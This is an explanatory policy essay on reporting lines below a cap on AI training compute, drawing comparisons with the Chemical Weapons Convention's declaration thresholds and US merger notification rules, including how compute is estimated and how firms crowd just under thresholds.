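# Declaration bands: requiring notice of AI training runs well below a compute cap

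## Why a single compute limit invites disputes, and what a lower reporting line adds

A declaration band is a range of activity that the law permits but that people must first report to an authority. It lies between a reporting line, below which nobody has to file anything, and a cap, above which the law forbids the activity. Governments have used versions of this arrangement for toxic chemicals, company mergers and military exercises. For artificial intelligence it exists so far mainly on paper. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts a treaty that would forbid training any AI model with more than 10^24 arithmetic operations and require advance notice of any training above 10^22. Whether a reporting line is worth having depends on whether developers would crowd just beneath it, how far below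 the cap it sits, and who has to prove what when a run near the cap is disputed. Such disputes are likely because nobody can measure the number of operations in a training run exactly.

### Training compute and the case for limiting it

That quantity is training compute. An AI model of the current kind is a very large set of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and a training run is the computation that sets or changes them. During a typical run, a program feeds the model text, compares the model's prediction of the next fragment with the real one, and adjusts the parameters slightly to shrink the error. It repeats this over trillions of fragments, called tokens. Nearly all the work is multiplying and adding numbers in floating-point form, the computer's version of scientific notation, so engineers measure the size of a run in floating-point operations, or FLOP. FLOP counts the total operations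 in a run, while a chip's speed is given in FLOP per second. The H100, a chip that Nvidia sells for AI work, has a peak speed of about 10^15 FLOP per second, and a thousand of them working at 40 per cent of that speed would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 29 days. *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's commentary on its own draft treaty, puts the cost of such a run at around a million dollars.

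A treaty against dangerous models would ideally limit what a model can do. The Institute objects that nobody knows what a model can do until someone has trained it, and by then it may be too late to contain it. Developers do, however, choose the amount of compute in advance. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, list four advantages of compute as a measure: it correlates with capability, developers can estimate it before training, outsiders can check it without seeing trade secrets, and it tracks cost, so a limit falls on the best-funded developers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that large runs need physical sites that draw a lot of power, and that states can restrict access to the advanced chips.

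Compute is only a rough proxy for danger. The Institute cites an estimate that the compute needed for a given capability falls about threefold each year, so a fixed cap allows stronger models over time unless progress in algorithms also stops (the draft treaty would restrict that research too). Small amounts of late training can also matter. Erben and colleagues describe a final tuning phase that used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP on a model that had already taken 4 × 10^25, about 80,000 times as much. The average gain was marginal, but they warn that techniques that use this little compute can sharply improve particular skills. These objections apply to any number chosen for the cap, but a treaty that sets one anyway still has to count the compute used in training.

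### Two ways to estimate a run

One method starts from the hardware. Multiply the number of chips by the peak speed of each, by the length of the run, and by the utilisation, which is the fraction of peak speed that the chips actually achieved. Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the methods page of a research group that keeps a database of AI models, works through ImageGPT, an image model from 2020 whose developer disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on an older Nvidia chip:

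2,500 chip-days × 86,400 seconds × 1.25 × 10^14 FLOP per second × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

The developer supplied the chip-days, but Epoch AI assumed the 16-bit number format and the utilisation of 30 per cent. Utilisation is the method's weak point. Epoch AI gives 30 to 50 per cent as typical for large runs, and Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60. Utilisation is this low because chips spend much of their time waiting for data or for an earlier step to finish. At 50 per cent, the estimate for the same ImageGPT run is 1.35 × 10^22.

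The other method starts from the model's architecture and its data. A prediction costs about two operations per parameter for each token, and working out the adjustments costs about four more, which gives

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

If a model uses only some of its parameters for each token, only those count. Erben and colleagues tried this shortcut on Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. It gave 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, about 6 per cent less than the 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count that allowed for long texts.

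The architecture method is usually more precise, but it requires information that developers keep confidential, such as the model's design and dataset size. Erben and colleagues therefore recommend that regulators use the hardware method, with the architecture method as a cross-check. They cite earlier work in which the two differed by at most a factor of 2, and they stress that both yield approximations.

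Hardly anyone checks developers' compute figures. Ansari finds that the European Union, the United States and the United Kingdom have all relied on self-reported numbers. Independent measurement is still limited to small experiments. *FLOP around and find out* tests an estimator that uses power draw and other signals from a machine with two older chips. After calibration on similar runs, its median error was 10.4 per cent when no one tried to disguise the workload. Measurement is much harder in a data centre with thousands of chips and an uncooperative owner.

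### Why two honest counts differ

Two people with perfect logs can still disagree, because they may not agree on which operations belong to the run.

Disputes can arise over number format. Chips can hold a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, and each halving roughly doubles their speed with little harm to the finished model. The European Commission (2025), in guidelines on the EU's AI Act, counts every operation once whatever its format, and so does the *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would count either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A run of 8 × 10^23 operations in 32-bit format counts as 8 × 10^23 under the Commission's rule. If one 32-bit operation equals two 16-bit ones, the same run counts as 1.6 × 10^24 under the treaty's rule, which would put it over a cap of 10^24. Outsiders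 often do not know the format. For one medical language model, Epoch AI reckons that this and a related gap in the published details could shift the compute estimate by a factor of four.

Developers start many experiments and abandon most of their branches. The Commission, the Forum, and Erben and colleagues all exclude the compute spent on abandoned branches because, even if developers learned from it, none of it went into the final model. An inspector who works from chip-hours alone can't separate it out. If a developer spends 8 × 10^23 FLOP on its final model and 3 × 10^23 on a branch it later drops, the inspector counts 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP, and only the developer's own records show how that total was divided.

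Rule-makers disagree more sharply about synthetic data, meaning training text that another model wrote. The Commission counts the compute used to generate it unless the data are publicly accessible, and a developer that generates 100 samples and keeps the best 10 must count the compute for all 100. Erben and colleagues would leave generation out under their own criteria, though they acknowledge that the preamble to the AI Act lists it among the activities that count. Distillation, in which a small model learns from the outputs of a larger one, raises a similar problem. According to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, current rules typically count the small model's training run and ignore the large one's. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's capabilities while using 3 per cent as much compute.

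Whether to count fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model, has also been unsettled. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) notes that the AI Act counts it, while Executive Order 14110, a 2023 US order since revoked, left the matter unclear. The counts differ most for combined models. If a developer fuses ten models of 10^25 FLOP each into one, Erben and colleagues would by default record only the largest component, 10^25 FLOP. The Commission's guidelines would include the compute behind all the combined parameters, or 10^26 FLOP.

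### A lawful run that looks unlawful

Suppose a treaty caps training runs at 10^24 FLOP, everyone agrees on what to count, and only measurement error remains. The inspectorate's estimates have a 95 per cent error factor of 2, meaning that 95 in 100 fall between half and double the true figure. The error is expressed as a factor because each estimate is a product of uncertain quantities; Epoch AI also states its confidence bands as factors. The standard model is the log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve centred on the logarithm of the true value. The example is illustrative, since there is no treaty inspectorate whose error could be measured.

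A developer trains a model with 8 × 10^23 FLOP, a fifth below the cap.

- In a bell curve, 95 per cent of cases lie within 1.96 standard deviations of the centre, so one standard deviation here is ln 2 ÷ 1.96 = 0.354.
- The distance from the run to the cap is ln(10^24 ÷ 8 × 10^23) = ln 1.25 = 0.223.
- That distance is 0.223 ÷ 0.354 = 0.63 standard deviations.
- The chance that an estimate lands more than 0.63 standard deviations too high is about 0.26.

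So this lawful run looks like a violation about one time in four, and by the same arithmetic a run of 1.25 × 10^24, which breaks the treaty, looks lawful about as often.

The false alarm rate depends heavily on the error factor. It falls to about 5 per cent with a factor of 1.3, which is close to the 30 per cent margin that the Commission allows in developers' own estimates. It rises to 37 per cent with a factor of 3 at 90 per cent confidence, the band that Epoch AI labels "confident". An inspectorate could protect honest developers by acting only on estimates above 2 × 10^24. It would then wrongly accuse a developer exactly at the cap one time in forty, but it would miss a run of 1.5 × 10^24 about four times in five. Near the cap, then, inspectors cannot tell from the estimate whether a run broke the limit, and rival governments can each interpret it to suit themselves.

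### What a lower line can do

A reporting line below the cap adds early notice, a record that predates any dispute, and a duty whose breach is easier to prove than a breach of the cap. It does not improve the measurement of compute. The draft treaty sets the line at 10^22 and the cap at 10^24, which is 100 times higher. How large that gap should be is a separate and difficult choice.

Notice is the simplest of these. *What information should be shared with whom "before and during training"?* (2025) proposes that companies disclose the expected dates and FLOP of a large run before it begins, so that governments can prepare. Erben and colleagues propose that developers give notice once they have allocated the chips, typically three to four weeks before the run. They add that such notice has limited value for assessing risk, because the model does not exist yet. This limitation matters less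 under a compute cap, because the dates, chips and planned FLOP are what an inspectorate wants to know.

The declaration also commits the developer to figures before anyone disputes them. Erben and colleagues would ask for the number and type of chips, the duration, the expected utilisation and the model's basic design. A developer that declares 2,000 H100s for twelve days at 40 per cent utilisation has committed itself to about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. If the chips are still busy on day twenty, the inspectorate can ask about a specific discrepancy. Without the declaration, it would have only its own uncertain estimate. A dishonest developer can file false figures, but it must then keep its chip logs and power bills consistent with them.

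Records of this sort are stronger evidence when they cover everything a set of chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe "compute accounting", in which a data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, lets verifiers check it, and then shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a prohibited run. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) applies the term to firms that rent out computing power and notes that a customer's total use is an upper bound on any single run. If a provider's records show that a customer used 7 × 10^23 FLOP in all, no run by that customer on the provider's chips can have passed 10^24 FLOP.

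The two thresholds differ most in how hard a violation is to prove. If inspectors discover an undeclared run of 8 × 10^23 FLOP, it is uncertain whether the run broke the cap, as discussed above. There is little doubt that it passed a reporting line at 10^22 FLOP, because it is 80 times larger than that line. Even Epoch AI's widest uncertainty band, for models about which outsiders have little more than guesses, is a factor of 31. To prove a reporting violation, the inspectors need to show only that a run of very roughly that size took place and that nobody declared it.

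It can also be unclear whether a run crosses the reporting line. ImageGPT falls just below 10^22 at a utilisation of 0.3 and just above it at 0.5, and a developer might split one run into several that each stay under the line. But the answer matters less than it does at the cap, because a developer unsure about the reporting line can file a declaration to be safe, while one unsure about the cap must shrink the run or risk a breach. A missing declaration also does not establish that the run was prohibited, and a treaty's drafters would have to decide how much to infer from the omission.

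### Lines below a ban and lines below closer scrutiny

The discussion so far assumes a reporting line below a prohibition, but many reporting lines sit below something milder. Heim and Koessler (2024), in an earlier paper also titled *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute thresholds should identify models for notification and then for evaluation and risk assessment, with the results informing which precautions to require. The AI Act takes this approach by giving developers of models above 10^25 FLOP extra duties while letting them continue. Similarly, in United States merger notification, a deal's size triggers a filing and a review but does not itself make the deal unlawful.

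If crossing a line only brings scrutiny, a miscount leads to an unnecessary review, and a firm that keeps just below the line is probably avoiding expense and delay. If there is also a ban at a higher level, a miscount can lead one state to accuse another of breaking it. A developer that plans to exceed the cap also has a strong reason to declare nothing, since an honest declaration would reveal the plan. Evidence that companies avoid filing duties is therefore good evidence that they find reporting a nuisance, but weaker evidence of how a government would behave close to a prohibition. The draft treaty of Scher and colleagues would give developers reasons both to avoid expense and delay and to conceal runs, because a run above its 10^22 line needs inspectors' approval as well as a report.

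## The Chemical Weapons Convention's declaration and inspection thresholds

The Chemical Weapons Convention sets a few reporting thresholds below a prohibition and many more below a threshold for closer scrutiny. Governments signed it in Paris in January 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It bans chemical weapons and requires member states to report the larger producers in their civilian chemical industry every year to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the treaty from The Hague. The OPCW's staff, known as the Technical Secretariat, inspect some of the reported sites. Most of the treaty's tonnage figures determine which sites a state must report and which may be inspected. They also limit how much a country may have, but only for the most dangerous chemicals.

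### A ban that depends on purpose

Article II of the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention* counts toxic chemicals and their precursors (the ingredients that react to form them) as chemical weapons unless the holder intends them for permitted purposes and the types and quantities fit those purposes. Lawyers call this rule the general purpose criterion. The permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement. A company may therefore make thousands of tonnes of phosgene, a toxic gas with large industrial uses, but an army that loads a few kilograms of it into shells breaks the treaty.

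Quantity still matters as evidence. If a laboratory needs grams of a poison for its stated work but holds a tonne, the amount does not fit that purpose, so the stock counts as a weapon whatever the director says.

The treaty also has three lists of chemicals, called schedules, which determine where the reporting and inspection rules apply. The annex that contains them states that they do not define chemical weapons. According to the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*, the drafters wanted the definition to cover unknown and future chemicals as well, which no list could do. In 2019 the member states changed the lists for the first time since the treaty took effect, adding three families of chemicals and one single chemical to Schedule 1, the strictest list. Weapons made from these substances were already illegal, but from June 2020 laboratories that made them for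 research also had to observe the Schedule 1 limits.

For most chemicals, a firm does not violate the treaty by exceeding one of its thresholds, however large the excess. Under a compute cap, by contrast, a training run above the limit would be a violation whatever the developer's purpose.

### The reporting and inspection lines

The Verification Annex, which contains the treaty's inspection rules, sets a yearly threshold for each class of chemical. Schedule 2 covers chemicals that pose a significant risk and that industry does not make in large commercial quantities. Part A lists toxic chemicals and part B lists precursors. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry may make in bulk. The rules also cover unlisted organic chemicals, meaning nearly all other carbon compounds. The OPCW uses the term PSF chemicals for those that contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine, elements also found in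 nerve agents and mustard gas. PSF chemicals have a lower reporting threshold.

| Class of chemical | Example | State must declare the site above | Site is open to routine inspection above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 2, part A, marked with an asterisk | BZ, an incapacitating agent | 1 kg | 10 kg |
| Schedule 2, part A, others | amiton | 100 kg | 1 tonne |
| Schedule 2, part B | thiodiglycol | 1 tonne | 10 tonnes |
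| Schedule 3 | phosgene | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes |
| Unlisted PSF chemicals | many pesticides | 30 tonnes of one chemical at one plant | 200 tonnes of one chemical at one plant |
| Unlisted organic chemicals in general | acetone | 200 tonnes in total at the site | 200 tonnes in total at the site |

The Schedule 2 thresholds apply to production, processing and consumption, while all the others apply to production alone. The inspection threshold is ten times the declaration threshold for Schedule 2 chemicals and about seven times for Schedule 3 and PSF chemicals. For other organic chemicals the two thresholds are the same, so every declared site in that category can be inspected.

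Between the declaration and inspection thresholds, the OPCW knows where a site is and what it makes but does not send routine inspectors. For example, a plant that consumes 4 tonnes a year of thiodiglycol, a precursor of mustard gas, falls in this range. If the plant later expects to use more than 10 tonnes, its government must tell the OPCW at least five days beforehand. According to the 2022 revision of the OPCW's *Declarations Handbook 2013* (2013), a guide for national authorities, any increase that takes a declared plant across a threshold requires a new declaration. The Secretariat should therefore learn in advance that a site is about to become open to inspection.

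### Schedule 1, where quantity does mark the limit

Schedule 1 contains sarin, VX, mustard gas and other substances with little or no peaceful use. A member state may have them only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes, such as testing gas masks. It may never hold more than one tonne in total for these purposes, or acquire more than one tonne in any year. A state that exceeds either limit breaks the treaty, whatever its reasons. Smaller limits apply within that total, depending on where production takes place.

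| Place of production | Purpose | Yearly amount | Declaration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories | research, medical, pharmaceutical | less than 100 g each | none |
| Other approved facilities | research, medical, pharmaceutical | more than 100 g, up to 10 kg each | required |
| One approved protective facility | protective | up to 10 kg | required from the first gram |
| The state's single small-scale facility | any of the four | within the national tonne | required from the first gram |

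A laboratory that makes 80 grams a year of a nitrogen mustard, a family that includes an old cancer drug, does not have to file anything. If it plans to make 150 grams, its government must approve the facility, send the OPCW a technical description at least 180 days before work starts, and file yearly declarations of past and expected production. The facility must also accept inspections and monitoring instruments, and it may make no more than 10 kilograms a year. The declaration band therefore runs from 100 grams to 10 kilograms, a ratio of 100, as in the draft AI treaty. A laboratory that makes exactly 100 grams falls under neither rule, because the exemption covers laboratories that make "less than 100 g" and the reporting rule covers facilities that make "more than 100 g".

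The 10-kilogram limit applies to each facility separately, so a government can lawfully make more elsewhere. The national limit of one tonne is the only absolute one, and the band below it covers nearly everything a state might do. No laboratory doing protective work, the kind most likely to take place in a defence ministry, is exempt.

A state can also break the treaty while holding far less than the one-tonne limit, because it may have only the types and quantities of chemicals that it can justify. A state that holds 300 kilograms of VX for a gas-mask programme that needs 2 kilograms would be in violation.

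Inspectors at the small-scale facility check that the state has declared its production correctly and that the total does not exceed one tonne. The treaty also limits the equipment, which makes this easier to check, since past output is hard to establish from an empty vessel. No reaction vessel may hold more than 100 litres, the combined volume of all vessels larger than 5 litres may not exceed 500 litres, and the production lines may not be set up for continuous operation. The inspectors measure the vessels on their first visit. Enough batches could still add up to more than one tonne, so they also rely on records and on instruments installed at the site.

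Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days before any transfer of a Schedule 1 chemical, however small. That delay is reasonable for nerve agent but awkward when a hospital needs a few milligrams of saxitoxin, a shellfish toxin on the same list, for a test. Since October 1999, governments have been allowed to give notice as late as the moment of transfer for saxitoxin shipments of 5 milligrams or less for medical or diagnostic purposes. Members can make technical changes of this kind without convening an amendment conference. A change is approved if the OPCW's Executive Council, a smaller governing body of member states, recommends it and no state objects within 90 days.

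### Working out which sites cross a line

The thresholds apply to calendar years. A state must declare a Schedule 2 site that passed the threshold in any of the previous three years or expects to pass it in the next one. If a site consumed 2 tonnes of thiodiglycol in 2022 and none afterwards, its government still had to declare it in 2023, 2024 and 2025. For Schedule 3, only the previous year and the next year count. For unlisted chemicals, only the previous year's production counts, and the state's update is due 90 days into the new year. A plant that makes unlisted chemicals and opens in January can therefore run for almost fifteen months before its first declaration is due.

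States file forecasts for Schedules 2 and 3 at least 60 days before the year begins, and they must declare extra activity at least five days before it starts. For Schedule 2, any increase over the forecast tonnage requires an amendment. Schedule 3 declarations give production only in broad ranges, such as 200 to 1,000 tonnes or 1,000 to 10,000, and a state amends the forecast only if a plant will move into a higher range. For example, a Schedule 3 plant that expects to produce 450 tonnes and produces 600 does not require an amendment.

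The treaty defines a site as one or more plants under one operational control with shared infrastructure, and a plant as a relatively self-contained building or area within it. The 30-tonne line for PSF chemicals applies to each plant. Three plants on one site that each make 25 tonnes of the same PSF chemical are therefore all below it, and their combined 75 tonnes are well below the 200-tonne line for the site. The 200-tonne line applies to the site's total production, but that total depends on how the owner divides the work among plants. If one plant makes 110 tonnes of an unlisted intermediate and a second turns it into 100 tonnes of finished product, both amounts count, so the total is 210 tonnes and the state must list the site. If a single plant carried out both steps, only the final 100 tonnes would count and the state would not have to list the site. There is a similar dispute over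 whether to count the compute spent on synthetic training data.

Only the weight of the scheduled chemical in a mixture counts towards a threshold, so 12 tonnes of a 65 per cent solution count as 7.8 tonnes. Weak mixtures are exempt from declaration. A firm that processes 100 tonnes of a mixture containing 40 per cent of a Schedule 2 precursor must declare 40 tonnes. If the mixture contains 30 per cent, the firm declares nothing, even though it handles 30 tonnes of the precursor, three times the inspection threshold. The treaty left these concentration limits for later agreement. Member states agreed on limits for precursors and for Schedule 3 in 2000, but did not agree on limits for the toxic chemicals in part A of Schedule 2 until December 2009, more than twelve years after the treaty took effect.

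Firms could also spread production over many small sites. As a partial safeguard, each government must report national totals for scheduled chemicals, with the threshold applied to the whole country's total. If ten firms each make 20 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical, none has a declarable site, but their government must report 200 tonnes. To do so, it must gather figures from firms too small to declare, and the OPCW's guidelines let each state decide how to collect them.

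### What inspectors compare with the declaration

At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors use records to check that production, processing and consumption match the declared levels and that nobody has diverted the chemical to a banned use. They also take samples to look for undeclared scheduled chemicals, especially those on Schedule 1. They can follow the material from the delivery area through the feed lines and reaction vessels to storage and waste treatment. A visit may last up to 96 hours and requires 48 hours' notice.

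Inspections at the other sites are lighter. They last at most 24 hours and come with 120 hours' notice, and inspectors see the records only if the host government agrees that they would help. The main aim is to confirm that the site is not making Schedule 1 chemicals. Inspectors also check that activities match the declaration, but they cannot easily audit the tonnage without a right to see the records. This matters less because the declaration gives only a range.

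The treaty limits how often these lighter inspections happen. For Schedule 3 and unlisted chemicals combined, a country receives at most three a year plus 5 per cent of its declared sites, and never more than 20. A country with 100 declared sites can receive eight, and any country with 340 or more can receive 20. For a country with 1,000 sites, that is at most one site in fifty. The Secretariat picks the sites at random, weighted by geography and by what it knows of each plant. In a country with a large chemical industry, an owner would gain little by holding production at 195 tonnes to avoid inspectors. Avoiding paperwork is a likelier motive for staying under the threshold.

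### Errors, mismatches and missing declarations

Trade figures have caused the most persistent trouble. Every state reports its imports and exports of Schedule 2 and Schedule 3 chemicals by partner country, so the Secretariat can match one government's exports against another's imports. The OPCW handbook calls the mismatches a major and long-standing problem and attributes them mostly to mundane causes. Some governments lack the laws to collect the data, some traders and customs officers do not know the rules, and some states apply different concentration limits to mixtures. If an exporter reports 100 tonnes of a mixture and the importer correctly reports the 40 tonnes of triethanolamine in it, 60 tonnes appear to be missing. A cargo that leaves in December and arrives in January causes a mismatch in both years' figures. The Secretariat writes to both governments and encourages them to compare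 records.

Governments fail to declare some sites that qualify and declare others that don't. They sometimes discover a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 site after it has operated for years, then declare only the latest year, and the omission may not be found until the first inspection. Under the handbook, they should amend all the earlier declarations as far as records allow. Many governments also declare additional activity too late, and the Secretariat learns of it from the next annual declaration or from an inspection. Some governments declare sites unnecessarily because they misunderstand what counts as production. For example, a factory that buys the active ingredient of a pesticide and only blends it has not produced anything in the treaty's sense. Mistakes like this account for a large proportion of the unnecessary inspections at plants that make unlisted chemicals. Most of these errors look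 like confusion rather than concealment, although a guide to filling in forms would be unlikely to include accusations of evasion.

If a listed site disappears from a government's declaration, the Secretariat cannot tell whether production fell below the threshold or the government forgot to file, so it urges states to list the sites that have dropped below the threshold. A site that makes unlisted chemicals stays on the list by default, with its old figures, until the government asks to remove it. This prevents sites from disappearing through neglect, but it also leads to occasional visits to plants that have closed.

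When a declaration is unclear, the Secretariat asks the government to clarify it. If the Secretariat can't decide whether a site is open to inspection because of the problem, it sends a reminder after 60 days and reports the matter to the Executive Council after 90 days without a reply. During an inspection, the team can ask for an explanation on the spot and have an unexplained object or building photographed. The team records unresolved questions in the inspection report, and the OPCW's Director-General takes them up with the government. If that fails, he must inform the Executive Council without delay.

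Governments can also question each other directly. A state that receives a request for clarification must answer within ten days. If the answer is unsatisfactory, the requesting state can ask the Council to obtain further clarification, with a group of experts if necessary. If doubts remain after 60 days, it can request a special session of all the member states. It can also demand a challenge inspection of any place in another member state, declared or not, with as little as 12 hours' notice. The Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours of the request. The inspected state has a right and a duty to make every reasonable effort to show that it has complied.

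### Small and flexible plants

Tonnage thresholds suit large plants that make the same product year after year. They work badly for multipurpose plants, which make a batch of one chemical, clean the vessels and switch to another. If a multipurpose plant makes 25 tonnes a year of each of six PSF chemicals and nothing else, the state doesn't have to declare it, because no single chemical reaches 30 tonnes and the total of 150 tonnes is below 200. A site that makes 50,000 tonnes of a common solvent must be declared, although the multipurpose plant, whose staff work with phosphorus and fluorine compounds all year, could switch to making a nerve agent more easily. The treaty requires inspectors to assess how readily a site could convert to making toxic chemicals, but only at Schedule 2 sites that are already above the inspection threshold.

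Defenders of the system can reply that the treaty's ban also applies below these thresholds. A workshop that makes one kilogram of sarin for use as a weapon violates the treaty whether or not its government had to declare it, and a challenge inspection can cover it. Lower thresholds would also add many harmless workshops to the list while the limit of 20 inspections per country stayed the same, so each site would be less likely to be inspected.

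A weakness of relying on challenge inspections is that a government must be willing to make an accusation and able to give its grounds. There are few figures on undeclared plants that could raise suspicion, so the evidence would have to come from intelligence or an informant. A declaration threshold based on equipment, like the vessel limits for Schedule 1, would catch multipurpose plants but would also require reports from many firms that have never made anything of concern.

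## Merger notification in the United States and deals priced just under the line

Mergers are better documented in public than small chemical plants are. Newspapers, company accounts and commercial databases record many deals that nobody reported to a regulator, so economists can study deals both below and above the reporting line. Much of their evidence comes from the United States, where the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976 requires the parties to a large merger to notify the government before they complete it.

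### Which deals the parties must report

Before the Act, rivals often combined quietly, in what lawyers called midnight mergers. The economist Thomas Wollmann writes in *How to Get Away with Merger* that they hoped their operations would be too entangled to separate by the time the government noticed. Challenging such a merger afterwards could take many years. Alec Stapp (2019), in *New Paper Reveals “Stealth” Consolidation But Competitive Effects Remain Hidden*, cites the El Paso Natural Gas Company's purchase of its only potential rival in one market, which the government fought for 17 years and through seven trips to the Supreme Court.

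Under the Act, both parties file a form with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, which enforce merger law. They must then wait before closing, usually 30 days but sometimes as few as 10. An agency can end the wait early, let it run out, or extend it by asking for more documents. If the agencies object to the deal, they can negotiate changes, such as the sale of some overlapping businesses, or sue to block it. They investigate only a minority of filings. Aggarwal and Baxamusa, in *Stealth Mergers and Investment Outcomes*, count 1,637 reported mergers in 2020, of which the agencies investigated 169.

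Whether a merger must be notified depends mainly on the value of the deal. On 17 February 2026 the minimum rose from $126.4 million to $133.9 million (Greenfield, Schneider and colleagues, 2026, *2026 HSR Threshold*). The FTC revises the figure every year in line with gross national product. For deals below a second, higher value, the parties must also be of a certain size, so a newly formed company with no backing may not have to notify a purchase. Deals in some industries, such as hotels, are largely exempt at any price.

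The threshold that applies is the one in force on the day the deal closes, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Federal Trade Commission Announces 2026 HSR Thresholds and Filing Fees* (2026). A $130 million purchase that closed on 10 February 2026 therefore needed a filing, but would not have needed one a week later. The filing fee for a deal of that size is $35,000, and it rises in steps to $2.46 million for deals of $5.869 billion or more. On a $134 million purchase, the fee is less than 0.03 per cent of the price, so companies that try to stay under the line are probably more worried about delay, legal costs or what the agencies might find. Parties that fail to make a required filing face fines of more than $50,000 a day, as Davis Polk's *Parties Sue FTC Seeking To Enjoin Implementation Of New HSR Rules* (2025) explains.

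A deal below the line is exempt only from the notice requirement. According to Wollmann's *Strategic announcements of nonreportable mergers*, the Act affects whether a deal is reportable, not whether it is legal. Another statute, the Clayton Act, lets the government challenge a merger of any size, even years after it closes. There is also no cap on deal size. A $50 billion merger may be lawful, while a $5 million merger of the only two clinics in a town may be illegal.

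### What happened when Congress raised the line

The original threshold was about $10 million to $15 million, and Congress did not adjust it for inflation, so more deals required notice every year. In February 2001 an amendment raised it to $50 million, and since 2005 it has grown with the economy. The 2001 change cut the number of notifications by 70 per cent almost immediately. Because it applied to all industries at once, economists could compare deals that no longer had to be reported with deals that still did.

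*Stealth Consolidation* (Wollmann 2019) covers more than 57,000 mergers over eighteen years. It uses difference-in-differences, a method that compares how two groups change over the same period. The "newly exempt" mergers were large enough to need a filing before 2001 but too small afterwards. The mergers in the other group were above $50 million and needed a filing throughout. If cheap credit or a booming stock market had caused a wave of mergers, the number should have risen in both groups.

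Some other change might still have affected small deals in particular, so Wollmann also compared mergers within an industry with mergers across industries. Usually only mergers within an industry face much antitrust risk. Among newly exempt deals, investigations fell by about 90 per cent, and mergers between competitors rose sharply relative to mergers across industries. Wollmann attributes nearly all of that rise to firms that no longer expected scrutiny.

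The result suggests that the old filing duty worked mostly by deterring companies from proposing certain deals. The agencies blocked few mergers in either period, on average 13 a year before the amendment and 9 a year after it, out of roughly 3,180 mergers a year in the sample. Judged only by the number of blocked deals, the programme would have seemed nearly irrelevant. Wollmann argues that deterrence matters far more than the cases the agencies bring, and that it also saves them the cost of fighting those cases.

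### Measuring the crowd below a line

If parties deliberately keep deals small enough to avoid a filing, deal values should pile up just under the threshold. Economists call the pile-up bunching, and they estimate its size by asking how many deals would have been there if the threshold did not exist. The usual procedure has a few steps:

- Sort the deals into narrow bands by value and count the deals in each.
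- Set aside the bands close to the threshold, where the parties' behaviour may have distorted the count.
- Fit a smooth curve to the remaining bands, and use it to predict the counts in the bands set aside.
- Subtract the predicted count just below the line from the observed one, and divide by the predicted count.

The result is the excess mass:

excess mass = (observed deals − predicted deals) ÷ predicted deals

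Suppose the threshold is $100 million and the fitted curve is a straight line that falls by eight deals per $10 million band.

| Deal value | Predicted deals | Observed deals | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| $80–90 million | 76 | 75 | −1 |
| $90–100 million | 68 | 95 | +27 |
| $100–110 million | 60 | 42 | −18 |
| $110–120 million | 52 | 53 | +1 |

The 95 deals below the line are 27 more than the expected 68, an excess mass of about 40 per cent. There are 18 fewer deals than expected just above the line, presumably because the parties moved them below it. The other nine could have been reduced from well above the line, could be deals that would not have happened if the parties had to file, or could be due to chance. The calculation cannot show which deals were kept below the line on purpose, so an agency that wanted to penalise a particular company would need documents or testimony about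 that company's deal.

The answer depends on the shape of the curve and on how many bands the researcher excludes. Parties also like round numbers, so a cluster of deals at $50 million in 2002 could be partly habit. Habit is a less plausible explanation for a cluster just under $126.4 million. A threshold that changes every year helps, because a cluster caused by the filing rule should move with it.

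*Stealth Acquisitions and Product Market Competition*, a summary by John Kepler, Vic Naiker and Christopher Stewart on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, reports an abnormal number of US deals just under the notification threshold from 2001 to 2019. The cluster moved with the threshold each year. It did not appear in the hotel and real-estate industries, where no filing is due at any price, or at the following year's threshold, which was not yet in force. The version published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2023 reports approximately 40 per cent more deals than expected just below the thresholds. Researchers have found similar crowding among firms that keep their headcount below a regulatory limit.

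The contracts suggest how parties keep the price down. Kepler, Naiker and Stewart report that buyers in these deals pay a smaller premium and compensate the sellers in other ways. Deals just under the line more often include earnouts, which are later payments that depend on how the business performs and give the buyer's managers some discretion over the value they assign to the deal. Buyers more often extend the insurance that protects the target's directors, and accept larger losses before they can claim damages from the seller. Target chief executives are more likely to keep a job afterwards, and sellers are more likely to receive the whole payment in cash. Each of these terms is common in ordinary deals, but it is suspicious that they are more common in deals priced just under the line.

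In the typical deal priced just under the notification threshold, a listed company buys a private one, whose value only the two sides know. Aggarwal and Baxamusa found no bunching under the threshold when both companies were listed, and in those deals the targets' shareholders received higher premiums below the threshold than above it. A public share price and a shareholder vote leave little room to adjust the figure. A developer's estimate of its own training compute resembles the price of a private company, because it rests on the developer's internal figures and its choices about what to count. An inspectorate should expect more bunching if it relies on such estimates than if it can measure the compute independently.

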